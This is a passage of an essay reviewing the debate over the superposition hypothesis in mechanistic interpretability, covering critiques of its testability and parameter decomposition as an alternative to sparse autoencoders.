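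Some researchers regard superposition as an example of how theory should guide their field. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* calls the path from toy models to SAEs a "compelling case study" and proposes following it with ideas from physics. Shi and colleagues organize their September 2026 survey around superposition and connect it to scaling, robustness and computational requirements. Linking this many questions doesn't show that the answers are right, and they grade the answers separately.

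Others think the field has treated a hypothesis as settled. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact" in large language models, and dictionary learning can find interpretable features without it. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from a shortage of dimensions, how much from rotated features and how much from redundancy caused by noise in training. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had found the theory useful but wrote that "it still isn't that tested".

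*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that across mechanistic interpretability, a skeptic can't tell a real mechanism from a story fitted to noise unless researchers set numerical thresholds before the analysis. The early work on superposition is open to this objection. It includes many measurements, but researchers seldom said in advance what result in a real network would count as a failure.

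Defenders can reply that the theory has become more precise. The charge of looseness applies to the general hypothesis but not to its best recent versions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes features that a linear decoder can recover from those that need a nonlinear one, and Shi and colleagues require a stated decoder and tolerance. Once the decoder and tolerance are fixed, a researcher could name 1,000 properties, none of them redundant, and test whether one decoder can read them all from a layer with 768 dimensions. The test could refute the claim about those properties but not the broader claim that the layer has some features in superposition, because an advocate could always propose a different list.

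Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the attempt to explain a model from its smallest parts. They doubt that anyone can compress a large model's terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to grasp without losing the rare cases where risks often arise. They prefer representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Their argument is a reason to doubt that a short, complete explanation is possible, but not a reason to doubt superposition, which they don't discuss, because a model with millions of overlapping features would be just as hard to summarize as they say.

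### Taking apart the weights instead

Two of the three people behind Conjecture's report, Sharkey and Braun, have since moved from activations to parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that an SAE or a similar tool approximates a network with functions unlike the network's own. This makes it hard to work out which weights to edit, or how the network will behave on other kinds of text. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces:

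W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Piece c takes the dot product of its input with V_c and multiplies U_c by the result. The pieces must add up to the original weights, with a correction term for any remainder. For any given input, as few pieces as possible should matter, and the rest should be removable without changing the output. To enforce this, training searches for the combination of full or partial removals that changes the output most.

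That requirement should prevent feature splitting. Suppose a general operation for base64 text were split into one copy for letters and another for digits. On letters, the network would still work with the digit copy removed. But if the digit copy stayed, the network would perform the shared operation twice and its output would change. Since the output must stay the same whichever unneeded units are removed, the requirement rules out this split. SAE training doesn't test the effect of leaving an unneeded unit on, so it doesn't rule out splitting in this way.

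Bushnaq and colleagues got promising results when they applied the method to a very small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They compared the pieces with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. The pieces were about as interpretable as the transcoders' features and showed less splitting. Some pieces spanned several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

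Parameter decomposition competes with SAEs more than with superposition theory. Bushnaq and colleagues allow a matrix to be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so that the method can find computations on features in superposition. Their method replaces the tool and the unit of analysis but remains compatible with both claims in the theory's hard core. Whether it needs the second claim, that networks have overlapping features, is an open question, because allowing for such features doesn't show that a network has them.
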